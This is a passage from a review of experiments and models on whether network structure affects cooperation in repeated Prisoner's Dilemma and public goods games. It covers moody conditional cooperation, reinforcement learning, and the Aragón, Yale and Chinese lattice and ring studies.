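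In the first round, only the number of neighbours matters, because the cooperators' positions are random. Lattices and random graphs with four neighbours per player would both show 52 per cent cooperation. The shape of the graph can begin to matter later, once neighbours have influenced each other. If the players form separate triangles instead of a ring, everybody still has two neighbours, and cooperation again goes from 40 to 64 to 78 per cent under the "at least half" rule, but then it stops rising. Every triangle that started with a cooperator now cooperates fully, and the 22 per cent that started without one can never change. On the ring, cooperation reaches those players from further along. Topology therefore affects cooperation here even though both graphs have the same degree and the players know nothing about payoffs.

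Research on how behaviour spreads has long used such rules. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes Duncan Watts's threshold model, in which people adopt a behaviour once a given share of their neighbours has adopted it. On large random graphs where people have k neighbours on average, a single adopter can set off a cascade through the whole network only if the threshold is below 1/k, because one adopter makes up 1/k of the neighbours of a person with k neighbours. A threshold of 20 per cent therefore allows such a cascade at k = 4 but not at k = 8.

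The positions of the first cooperators can matter as well. In simulations of conditional cooperators with thresholds, *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022) found that some cooperation always survived on a scale-free graph if the best-connected players started as cooperators, but not always if the starting cooperators were chosen at random. Players in this model also changed their links, so the result does not directly apply to fixed graphs.

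### Ignoring payoffs is not enough

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conjecture that networks may play no role in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under any rule that ignores neighbours' payoffs. The threshold rule is a counterexample. They cite the work of Roca and colleagues on best response as support, but the exception in that work, the Stag Hunt, counts against the conjecture because best response amounts to a threshold rule there. Lattices helped cooperation when one third of the players cooperated at the start, but hindered it when two thirds did, because the same mechanism then let blocks of defectors grow. When half cooperated at the start, the two effects balanced and the graph seemed irrelevant, so a test at a single starting level could have missed its influence.

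Learning from one's own payoffs can also make the graph irrelevant. Cimini and Sánchez (2014) simulated moody players who adjusted the parameters of their rule over time, in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*. In one version, players became more likely to repeat an action that had earned them at least the payoff they aspired to. If this target was between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, about 30 per cent cooperated on every graph and in a well-mixed population. Cimini and Sánchez attribute this to players "not even looking at each other" when they learn.

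When aspirations were below the payoff for mutual defection, however, cooperation could survive only on fixed networks. A player's earnings depend on the neighbours' moves, so the graph can still matter through those earnings. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, likewise found that a learning model of this kind can reproduce both the presence and the absence of network reciprocity, depending on b/c and the number of neighbours.

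In other versions, Cimini and Sánchez let players copy the parameters of neighbours who earned more. The final level of cooperation then generally depended strongly on the graph, even though every player still followed a moody rule. The result of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues therefore holds when players' rules stay fixed, or at least do not spread from successful players to others.

### Three explanations for an absent effect

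If an experiment finds the same level of cooperation on two graphs, the players may have a near-linear conditional response, so that increases and decreases in cooperation cancel out. They may also be ignoring their neighbours. A population that always defects, or that cooperates 30 per cent of the time whatever other players do, will do so on any graph. Or the graph may have an effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

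Researchers can tell the first two cases apart by the response function, which should be close to flat if players ignore their neighbours and rise in a roughly straight line if their responses cancel. For moody players' responses to cancel, the slopes after cooperating and after defecting should also be similar, or cooperators should rarely cluster. Researchers can check for clustering by comparing the share of links on which both players cooperated with x². The response needs to be straight only over the range that players encounter. For example, a threshold at 80 per cent has little influence if no player ever has more than half of their neighbours cooperating.

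A stronger check is to measure the response function on one graph, simulate players with that function on the other, and compare the predicted cooperation with the cooperation observed there. If the simulation predicts a clear difference between the graphs that the experiment did not find, either the experiment was too small or the measured function leaves out something that players respond to.

*Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) came close to such a test with people. Groups of 24 played a public goods game on five graphs in which every player had five neighbours, and average contributions did not differ significantly between graphs. Suri and Watts then replaced four players with programs that always gave everything or always gave nothing. Contributions rose when the programs gave everything and fell when they gave nothing,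 so people were responding to their neighbours. A program's neighbours also behaved more alike when they were linked to each other, but they did not give more on average. A linear response with equal slopes predicts this result, because the graph then changes how similar neighbours are but not the average contribution.

People next to two generous programs gave less than people next to one, though, so the response was not linear throughout. Suri and Watts also had only three to eight all-human games per graph, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

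The number of games matters more than the number of players, because players in the same game influence each other and so are not independent observations. Suppose cooperation varies between games on the same graph with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With four games on each of two graphs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the experiment would usually miss a real effect of 5 points. With one game per graph, there is no way to estimate from the results how much games on the same graph vary.

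All three explanations could also apply to language models. Llama 4 cooperated at similar levels on the lattice and the heterogeneous network of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, but its responses did not consistently follow a straight line, so we cannot assume that the linear explanation carries over from people.

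## Do people play as conditional cooperators?

Many people cooperate more when others have cooperated. Economists have measured this by asking people in advance how they would respond to each level of cooperation. In the experiments on graphs, researchers instead estimate the response from people's moves over many rounds. Researchers found moodiness with the second method, which provides less information about what any one person was doing.

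### Asking people in advance

Economists test for conditional cooperation with the public goods game. *The determinants of trust* describes a version played by large representative samples in six OECD countries. Each of four people receives 10 units and decides how many to put into a joint project. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.6 and divide it equally among the four. Each unit contributed therefore returns 0.4 units to every member, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. In a single round, people who care only about their own earnings and understand the game contribute nothing.

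Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, looked for conditional cooperators in such a game using the "strategy method", which *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation* credits to the economist Reinhard Selten. Participants state how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, which gives a complete response function for each person, even for averages that might never arise in play. About half of the participants were conditional cooperators, and about a third were free riders, who contributed nothing regardless of what the others did.

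Later samples have given broadly similar shares. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation study, classified 53.6 per cent of its comparison group as conditional cooperators and 21.4 per cent as free riders, while 25 per cent fitted neither description. The group's average contribution fell from 4.93 units in the first round of a repeated game to 3.14 in the tenth.

Conditional cooperation is also a matter of degree. *The determinants of trust* measures it by the slope of a straight line fitted to each person's answers. A slope of 1 means the person gives one more unit for each extra unit the others give on average, and a slope of 0 means the person ignores what they give. But the questions do not mention the person's own last move, so they cannot detect moodiness.

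### Counting moves on a lattice

Grujić and colleagues did detect conditional cooperation in their 2010 experiment. They placed 169 students from an engineering campus near Madrid on the 13 by 13 lattice and paid them the weak payoffs in euro cents. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds with neighbours reshuffled every round, then 58 rounds with a new set of fixed neighbours. After each round they saw their neighbours' moves and earnings.

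Cooperation started above 50 per cent and levelled off after about 25 rounds at a low but steady rate. When neighbours became fixed again in the third part, it restarted at only 32 per cent and fell faster. Grujić and colleagues sorted the players by how often they cooperated:

| Type of player | First part (fixed) | Second part (reshuffled) | Third part (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
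| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

"Mostly" means more than two thirds of the time, however many neighbours had cooperated. Everyone less consistent than that counts as a conditional cooperator, so a person with that label may not have responded to the neighbours. The shares also depend on the cut-off, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues set at 80 per cent. Between the first and third parts, the conditional group shrank from 74 to 54 per cent of players, and the two groups of defectors together grew from 24 to 41 per cent.

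The moody pattern was clearest in the third part. Players who had just cooperated were more likely than not to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

Such a pattern could arise without players responding to their neighbours, for example if cooperation fell everywhere at the same time. To rule this out, Grujić and colleagues kept each player's sequence of moves but randomly reassigned the players' positions on the lattice a thousand times. The link between players' moves and their neighbours' moves disappeared, so it must have depended on who the actual neighbours were.

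They also considered whether people had cooperated conditionally at first and then stopped for good. If so, players who had just cooperated should have become less likely to cooperate again as the game went on. But their responses in the first 20 and last 20 rounds were about the same. The only noticeable change was that, in the first part, players became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting.

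With reshuffled neighbours, the response after cooperating reversed, and conditional cooperators became less likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues take this as evidence that conditional cooperation is a form of direct reciprocity. However, the same students played all three parts in the same order, so experience may have contributed to the reversal. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* compared separate groups of students and found no significant difference in how those with fixed neighbours and those with reshuffled neighbours changed their moves.

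Cimini and Sánchez count at least five independent experiments that show the moody pattern, including one with visitors aged 17 to 87 at a fair in Barcelona.

### Do people copy high earners?

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues looked for imitation among 400 German students. The students played 25 rounds in groups of 16 on a 4 by 4 lattice, and 15 of the 25 groups had fixed neighbours. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing.

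At first, 62 per cent of choices in the groups with fixed neighbours matched the rule "imitate the best". In the model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, players initially copy the best earner only 24 per cent of the time and choose at random the other 76 per cent. Because there are only two possible moves, half of the random choices match the rule by chance, which gives 24 + 38 = 62 per cent.

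The share of choices that do not match imitation falls by about 4 per cent per round in the model, from 38 per cent to about 15 per cent in the last round. This is weak evidence that people learned to imitate, because a defector among defectors who keeps defecting also counts as an imitator, and such players became common as cooperation declined. People also often switched to a move that none of their neighbours had made. When all four neighbours had made the same move as the player, 28 per cent of cooperators and 25 per cent of defectors switched.

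Even so, players were more likely to switch the more a neighbour who had made the opposite move had outearned them, and the Fermi curve described this well. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) re-examined these data together with the lattice data from Madrid and from the 625-person experiment in Zaragoza, and found the moody pattern in all three. Between 63 and 76 per cent of moves matched those of the best earner, but about as many did when positions were randomly reassigned.

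They explain the Fermi curve as a side effect of moody play. The gap in earnings varies with the number of cooperating neighbours, since a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns little and sees the defectors earn more. Among players in the German experiment with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the gap no longer predicted who would switch. Simulated moody players who ignored earnings also produced curves close to the observed ones, but simulated players who followed the Fermi rule did not produce the moody pattern.

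Dividing the data this way leaves fewer observations in each comparison, so a weak effect of earnings could have gone unnoticed. A more direct test is to hide the earnings. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 by 4 lattices. Eighty saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the moves. In both conditions, cooperation started at about 50 per cent and fell to around 30 per cent within roughly ten rounds.

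Individual choices did differ depending on whether people could see their neighbours' earnings. According to Grujić and Lenaerts's regression, people changed their move about 29 per cent of the time when they and their neighbours had earned the same. When the neighbours had earned ten points more, this rose to about 35 per cent for people who could not see the earnings and 44 per cent for those who could. Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this as imitation, but concede that it could also be an emotional reaction to falling behind. They also treat every decision as independent although there were only nine groups, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The phrase "payoff irrelevance" in the subtitle of the 2014 comparison is therefore probably too strong for individual choices, even though showing the earnings made little difference to overall cooperation.

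Both conditions again showed the moody pattern. In another regression, players who had just cooperated were 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate again, while each cooperating neighbour added fewer than three points. All four neighbours together therefore had about a third as much effect as the player's own last move.

### Where might moodiness come from?

Moodiness could be a by-product of people learning from their own earnings, without considering what their neighbours did. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated players of this kind. Each has a probability p of cooperating and a fixed aspiration level A, the payoff above which it is satisfied. After each round, the player compares its average payoff per neighbour, r, with A:

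s = tanh(β(r − A)).

The result s lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the player is satisfied. The parameter β sets how strongly the player reacts. A satisfied player becomes more likely to repeat its last move, and a dissatisfied one less likely. For example, if the player has just cooperated, p becomes p + (1 − p)s if it is satisfied and p + ps if it is not.

The table applies this rule to a player with p = 50 per cent, β = 0.4 and A = 0.5. The payoffs are those of the strict game (3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector).

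| Last move | Cooperating neighbours | Average payoff | New value of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 of 4 | 0 | 40% |
| Cooperated | 3 of 4 | 2.25 | 80% |
| Defected | 0 of 4 | 1 | 40% |
| Defected | 3 of 4 | 4 | 6% |

Cooperating neighbours raise the payoff of any move, so they encourage a cooperator to keep cooperating and a defector to keep defecting. In the simulations, players also make the wrong move by mistake 20 per cent of the time, which narrows the differences between the four probabilities. They become 44, 68, 44 and 23 per cent.

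Ezaki and colleagues obtained the human pattern when the aspiration level, A, was between the payoff for cooperating against a defector and the payoff for mutual defection, which are 0 and 1 here. At A = 2, mutual defection pays less than the aspiration level, so a defector among defectors tends to switch to cooperation, and so cooperates more often than a cooperator in the same position. People do the opposite. At A = −1, every payoff is above the aspiration level, and the response to neighbours mostly disappears.

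In an earlier learning model, Cimini and Sánchez instead had players adjust the parameters of a moody rule. They tried update rules including several kinds of imitation and best response, but only reinforcement learning led to stable parameters similar to those fitted to people. Adding players who always defect lowered overall cooperation but did not change these parameters.

Ezaki and colleagues object that moodiness is built into this model. After a player has cooperated, the intercept and slope of its response line move towards the same value, so any outcome other than permanent defection looks moody. The models also differ in their aspirations. Cimini and Sánchez set them between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, but in the model of Ezaki and colleagues, players with aspirations in that range do not behave like people.

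*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on 200 Japanese students. The students played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Half kept the same partners throughout each game, and the others changed partners every round.

With fixed partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, students cooperated more when their partners had cooperated, even if they themselves had just defected. Their own last move changed how much they cooperated overall but not how strongly they responded to their partners' moves. This moodiness is milder than on the lattices, and the graph should matter less under it.

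Horita and colleagues compared how well different models predicted each choice, using a score that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). In the Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed partners, two reinforcement-learning models scored 1,901 and 1,899, better than the moody rule (2,037) and plain conditional cooperation (2,423). In the public goods game with fixed partners, the moody rule did best.

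These results support learning in general more than the particular mechanism in the table. The fitted aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff, so every outcome satisfied the player and strengthened the last move, though to different degrees. The learning models may also have an advantage that has little to do with learning. They carry each person's history forward, so their predictions can reflect that somebody usually defects, whereas the moody rule uses only the last round. Their lead in the Prisoner's Dilemma was largest when partners changed every round, a condition in which the students did not respond to others' cooperation.

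A moody response curve is not enough to identify the rule people follow, because other models produce similar curves. Jung and Hoey simulated agents that choose actions to fit culturally shared feelings about their own and others' identities, such as "friend" or "scrooge", and found moodiness in more than two thirds of the cases they considered. In *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014), players sometimes copy a random neighbour and sometimes make a strategic choice. They look moody for a while, but usually end up all cooperating or all defecting. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) points out that an apparent defecting mood could be caution, and suggests letting people sit out games with particular neighbours to tell the two apart.

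### A mood or a mixture of people?

Moodiness could also be partly an artefact of pooling different types of player. Suppose half of a population cooperates 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Most of the players who cooperated in the last round are then from the first half. Players who just cooperated therefore do so again 68 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those who just defected, even though no player's choice depends on their own last move.

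A mixture of player types can also make cooperation rise more steeply with neighbours' cooperation among players who just cooperated than among those who just defected. Suppose half the players always defect and the rest are conditional cooperators, whose probability of cooperating rises from 20 per cent when no neighbours cooperated to 80 per cent when all did. If the two types are randomly mixed, everybody who just cooperated is a conditional cooperator, so that group's cooperation rate also rises from 20 to 80 per cent. Most of those who just defected are permanent defectors, so in the steady state their group's rate rises only from 8 to 33 per cent.

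Randomly reassigning positions cannot rule this out, because it keeps each player's sequence of moves intact. After reassignment in the 2014 comparison, the gap between players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected remained, but the response to neighbours disappeared once the first two rounds were left out. The response to neighbours is therefore real, but the gap could reflect moods, lasting differences between people, or both.

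Two findings suggest that pooling does not fully explain the pattern. Grujić and colleagues still found it in the 2010 data after removing everybody who nearly always cooperated or defected, although the remaining players may also have differed from one another. On the lattices, players who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, and were sometimes slightly less likely to. In a mixture of permanent defectors and ordinary conditional cooperators, they would have been more likely to cooperate, unless some people cooperated less when their neighbours cooperated more.

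Grujić and colleagues simulated players who all followed the same moody rule. The simulations reproduced the overall level of cooperation, but not the wide spread in earnings or the players who almost always cooperated or almost always defected. When they added different types of players, the simulations reproduced these as well. Separating moods from types would require estimating how each person responds, and Cimini and Sánchez say the existing data are too noisy for that.

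### Are conditional cooperators confused?

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play a public goods game with computers. Contributing could not help or repay anyone, yet participants divided into the same types as when they played with people, including conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their earnings also contributed more. Someone who wrongly believes that the most profitable contribution depends on what others give might match others' contributions without caring about fairness.

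Confusion could also explain why cooperation declines, because confused participants may be learning that contributing costs them money. The usual explanation is that conditional cooperators become disappointed with free riders. Most experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations because participants see both the others' decisions and their own payoffs. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland, and concluded that learning was the more important cause.

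In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), Wang and colleagues replied with two experiments in which participants had to pass a quiz on the incentives before starting. By their measure, only 2.5 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second then misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024), Strømland, Koppel and colleagues use a different test of understanding, the comprehension question from the 2016 study, and respond that 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment passed the quiz but answered this question wrongly.

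*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* also rejects confusion as an explanation for its results, because contributions were not random and only 2.8 per cent of participants reported not fully understanding the task. This evidence does not rule out confusion, since people who share a misconception can behave consistently and believe they understand.

The objection is weaker for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With fixed partners, cooperating need not be a mistake, because it can benefit a player if it leads others to cooperate later. If people were just confused, they should also respond to others' cooperation when their partners change every round. But under that condition, participants in Horita and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment did not, and participants in Madrid cooperated less. In Horita and colleagues' public goods game, however, students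 responded to others' contributions even when the groups changed every round. Either confusion or a norm of fairness could explain this.

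## Did the graph change cooperation in experiments with people?

Two experiments, each with more than a thousand participants, tested whether the graph affected cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same level of cooperation on a square lattice and on a scale-free network. Rand and colleagues found that people on a ring kept cooperating if the benefit of cooperation was high, they had few neighbours, and those neighbours stayed the same. The first experiment compared graph shapes, while the second compared fixed with reshuffled neighbours and few neighbours with many. This difference explains most, but not all, of the apparent conflict between their results.

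### A lattice against a scale-free network

In the first experiment, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. They all played at the same time, on a morning in December 2011, from their schools' computer rooms. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues randomly assigned 625 of them to the lattice and 604 to the scale-free network. If a student did not choose within 20 seconds, the computer repeated the student's last move nine times out of ten and made the opposite move otherwise. The computer made about a tenth of all moves.

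The students first played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours. On both networks, cooperation started at about 60 per cent, quickly fell to about 40 and then declined slowly to about 30. The two curves were nearly identical, though cooperation was slightly lower on the lattice from the start.

Only one game was played on each network, so Rand and colleagues count the result as two independent observations. This matters less with 600 people who influence each other only weakly than in small groups, where a few persistent defectors can lower everyone's cooperation and the problem would be serious. If individual cooperation rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 to 25 percentage points, and players are close to independent, the difference between the networks has a standard error of little more than one point. A topology effect of ten points would then have been obvious.

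Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also compared how individual cooperation rates were distributed on the two networks. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and report a gap of 0.107 with a p-value of 0.995. But they seem to have run the test on the heights of histogram bars instead of the players' cooperation rates. They list a mean of 0.037 for both samples, which is 1/27, the average bar height in a histogram with 27 bars. It cannot be an average cooperation rate, because at least 30 per cent cooperated in the game. A test on bar heights ignores which cooperation rate each bar stands for, so it would find no difference between a histogram and its mirror image. If 0.107 were the gap between the players' own rates, the p-value would be about 0.002. The test therefore doesn't support the claim that the networks did not differ,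 which rests on the two curves.

The students' responses to their neighbours were also similar on the two networks. The table gives the probability of cooperating according to the straight lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted.

| Network | Own last move | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice | Defected | 35% | 20% |
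| Scale-free | Cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Scale-free | Defected | 31% | 28% |

These lines are much flatter than those in the simulations of moody players. On the lattice the two slopes differ by 0.27, compared with 0.72 in the simulations, so the graph can affect cooperation even less. Putting the fitted lines into the mean-field equation gives steady cooperation of 37 per cent for the lattice and 39 per cent for the scale-free network, close to the level at which the fast initial drop ended. Even if all the cooperators on the lattice had been grouped in large blocks, cooperation in the next round would have been only about 6 percentage points higher than with random positions.

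The mean-field equation does not predict the slow decline that followed. The number of students who rarely cooperated kept growing, so Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the decline to conditional cooperators who gradually became defectors.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant trend in cooperation with the number of neighbours, and students with two, three and four neighbours all showed the moody pattern. But the network had few hubs. The formula used to generate it implies that about 57 per cent of the students had only two neighbours and about 17 students had ten or more. The experiment is therefore good evidence on whether such a network changes average cooperation, but weak evidence on how people in hubs behave.

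### The reshuffled rounds came second

After the fixed rounds, the same students played another 59 rounds in which the computer moved everybody to a random position before each round. Cooperation started at about the low level where the first phase had ended and declined further. Many more students now almost never cooperated, while the small group that nearly always cooperated stayed about the same size.

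It is hard to tell how much of this was due to reshuffling, because every student had already played 51 rounds. Cooperation restarted at a low level in the third part of the Madrid experiment, which suggests that experience alone can lower the starting level. Comparing average cooperation between phases would therefore overstate the benefit of fixed neighbours, while habits carried over from the first phase could hide a real benefit. The comparison between the lattice and the scale-free network does not have this problem, because both groups played the phases in the same order.

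### Rings with two, four or six neighbours

Rand and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate groups. In their first experiment, 109 participants at Yale played 50 rounds on rings of about eight people, each with two neighbours, and b/c was 6. In seven groups participants kept the same neighbours throughout, and in the other six the neighbours were reshuffled every round.

Cooperation did not differ significantly between the conditions in the first round. It then stayed stable with fixed neighbours and declined with reshuffled ones. In the second half of the game, the odds of cooperating with reshuffled neighbours were 0.43 times the odds with fixed ones. For example, if 60 per cent cooperated with fixed neighbours, about 39 per cent would cooperate with reshuffled ones. The difference was still significant (p = 0.03) when Rand and colleagues treated each of the 13 groups as a single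 observation, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

The second experiment had 1,163 online participants in 48 groups of about 24. They played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Rand and colleagues tested every combination of k = 2, 4 and 6 with b/c = 2, 4 and 6, giving nine conditions with fixed neighbours. The rule b/c > k holds in three of them: k = 2 with b/c = 4 or 6, and k = 4 with b/c = 6.

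In these three conditions, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game, while in the other six it kept falling. By the last round, the odds of cooperating were about twice as high where the rule held. Part of this difference was due to higher benefits, and adjusting for b/c lowers the odds ratio to about 1.6 (p = 0.047). Cooperation was no higher in conditions where b/c equalled k than in those where b/c was below k.

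Rand and colleagues also ran reshuffled versions of the three favourable conditions, and cooperation declined in them. They did not run reshuffled versions of the other six, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether fixed neighbours also helped when b/c was no higher than k, for example by slowing the decline.

### Did clusters of cooperators make the difference?

Rand and colleagues measured clustering by "assortment", the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus the same share among a defector's neighbours. It averaged 0.14 in the three favourable conditions with fixed neighbours, so if 50 per cent of a defector's neighbours cooperated, about 64 per cent of a cooperator's did. It was about zero in the other six conditions and in the reshuffled games.

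This was not quite enough for cooperators to earn as much as defectors. Compared with a defector, a cooperator gains b times the assortment per neighbour but loses c. The two therefore earn the same when assortment equals c/b, which is 0.25 for b/c = 4 and 0.17 for b/c = 6. In line with this, cooperators in the favourable conditions earned about 7 points less per round than defectors, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the other conditions they earned 43 points less.

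The result agrees with the b/c > k rule, but it does not show that people followed the process the rule assumes. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule for players who copy successful neighbours. In the experiment, defectors were still, if anything, slightly more successful on average than cooperators. An imitator compares only nearby players, so copying may have favoured cooperation in some places, but the averages show no general advantage for cooperators.

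Rand and colleagues suggest another explanation that involves no copying. People might keep cooperating as long as they earn at least zero, which is what they would earn if everybody defected. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. With k = 4 and b/c = 6, one cooperating neighbour is enough, since the player receives 60 points and spends 40. With b/c = 2, the player would need at least two cooperating neighbours to avoid a loss.

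This is conditional cooperation with a threshold, so the number of neighbours can matter a great deal. The finding that small neighbourhoods help when benefits are high is therefore not evidence against conditional play. Steeply moody players could produce a similar pattern, since in simulations they cooperated much more in fixed pairs than in a large population.

### One disagreement remains

Cooperation fell by half during the fixed phase in Aragón, although conditions there should have favoured it by the same rule. The weak game's equivalent of b/c, about 5.67, is higher than the average number of neighbours on either network. Different comparisons cannot explain why the two results disagree, because both concern how cooperation develops with fixed neighbours.

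Rand and colleagues point to the small number of games and also suggest that secondary-school students may have experimented more. Clusters of cooperators break up if their members keep defecting for no apparent reason. In Rand and colleagues' favourable conditions, cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection only 5 per cent of the time. The line fitted to the lattice data in Aragón gives a figure of 42 per cent. That rate is high enough to destroy clusters, but it does not explain why the students defected so often.

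The payoffs may be part of the reason. Defecting in a cluster of cooperators raises a player's earnings by 43 per cent in the weak game, from 7 to 10 per neighbour, but by only 20 per cent when b/c = 6. In the benefit-and-cost form, a 43 per cent increase corresponds to a b/c of about 3.3, which is less than the number of neighbours on the lattice, four. Describing the weak game by a single ratio may therefore make it look more favourable to clusters than it was. Nobody can tell from these two experiments whether the payoffs or the participants mattered more.

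### What the other experiments add

*Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007) compared rings, random graphs and small-world graphs in games of 18 people with four neighbours each on average. Cooperation over 80 rounds was significantly lower on the small-world graphs than on the other two. However, Suri and Watts point out that the gap was about as large in the first 20 rounds as over the whole game, so it probably arose because the groups happened to start at different levels of cooperation. The statistical links between cooperation and graph structure also disappeared once Cassar controlled for differences between sessions.

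The public goods games of Suri and Watts also showed no significant effect of graph shape, and they covered a wider range of clustering. The graphs ranged from four separate groups of six, each fully connected (clustering of 1), to a random graph with almost no clustering (0.09). With a range that wide, a strong effect would probably have shown up even in 23 games.

Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), in *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, tested whether local interaction raises cooperation, as models of imitation predict, and found that it can even lower cooperation. According to Rand and colleagues, b/c was 5 in these experiments and participants had four or ten neighbours, so the rule held in some of the games. But participants had to work out the payoffs from what they and their neighbours earned, which may have led them to experiment a lot.

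A later experiment found a much larger benefit from fixed neighbours. In *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2017), students at two Chinese universities played 50 rounds with two neighbours each. The median participant cooperated in 38 per cent of rounds on a fixed ring, but in only 4 per cent when the neighbours changed every round. Cooperation on the fixed ring rose slightly after the first ten rounds. With four fixed neighbours, the median was 9 per cent.

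Li and colleagues present this as confirmation of the earlier result, but their game does not satisfy b/c > k by the formula that Rand and colleagues use. A cooperator pays 1 to give the other player 3, while a defector gains 1 and takes 1 from the other player. Switching from defection to cooperation therefore costs 2 and gives the other player 4 more, so the effective b/c is 2, which equals the number of neighbours. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, a b/c equal to the number of neighbours was not enough for stable cooperation.

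The rule therefore cannot fully explain when fixed neighbours help. Reciprocity is a plausible alternative. On a ring with two neighbours, a player's move makes up half of what each neighbour sees, compared with a quarter when there are four, so neighbours can more easily notice it and respond. Li and colleagues also found that people who cooperated more earned more on the fixed ring and less when neighbours changed, as expected if fixed neighbours reciprocated. They ran only two sessions per condition and treated participants as independent, which makes their p-values too small, but the difference between 38 and 4 per cent is large.

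The table groups the results by contrast. The ratio is b/c or its equivalent.

| Experiment | Comparison | Ratio | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar | Three graph shapes | 4 | 4 on average | No clear difference |
| Suri and Watts | Five graph shapes | 2.67 | 5 | No clear difference |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Lattice and scale-free | 5.67 | 4 and 3.13 on average | No visible difference |
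| Rand and colleagues, at Yale | Fixed and reshuffled | 6 | 2 | More cooperation with fixed neighbours |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed and reshuffled | 2 | 2 | 38% and 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Few and many neighbours | 2 | 2 and 4 | 38% and 9% |

Keeping the same neighbours does not always raise cooperation. In the German experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, with k = 4 and b/c = 3, people cooperated no more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones. Rand and colleagues use such cases to argue that repeated play alone cannot explain their result. But reciprocity should itself be easier with fewer neighbours and larger benefits, so the lack of an effect in these cases, at k = 4 and above, does not rule it out as the explanation.

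Comparing a ring with a set of separate triangles would be a cleaner test, because everyone has two permanent neighbours in both. If cooperation were equally high in the triangles, repeated play in a small group would be enough to explain the cooperation in the ring.

### Players who learn from their own earnings

Ezaki and Masuda simulated a hundred players on a ring, with either fixed or reshuffled neighbours. The players followed the reinforcement-learning rule that Ezaki and colleagues used to explain moodiness. Fixed neighbours raised cooperation in some simulations but not in others.

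The next table applies the rule to a player who has two neighbours, had an 80 per cent probability of cooperating, and did cooperate. It uses c = 1, takes the aspiration level of 1 and sensitivity of 0.2 from one of the simulations, and leaves out mistakes.

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff per neighbour, b/c = 6 | New probability | Payoff per neighbour, b/c = 2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
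| 0 of 2 | −1 | 50% | −1 | 50% |
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 84% | 0 | 64% |
| 2 of 2 | 5 | 93% | 1 | 80% |

With b/c = 6, one cooperating neighbour is enough to encourage a player to keep cooperating, so two adjacent cooperators can sustain each other's cooperation for a long time, but only if they stay neighbours. With b/c = 2, even two cooperating neighbours do not make a player more likely to cooperate, so keeping the same neighbours does not help sustain cooperation.

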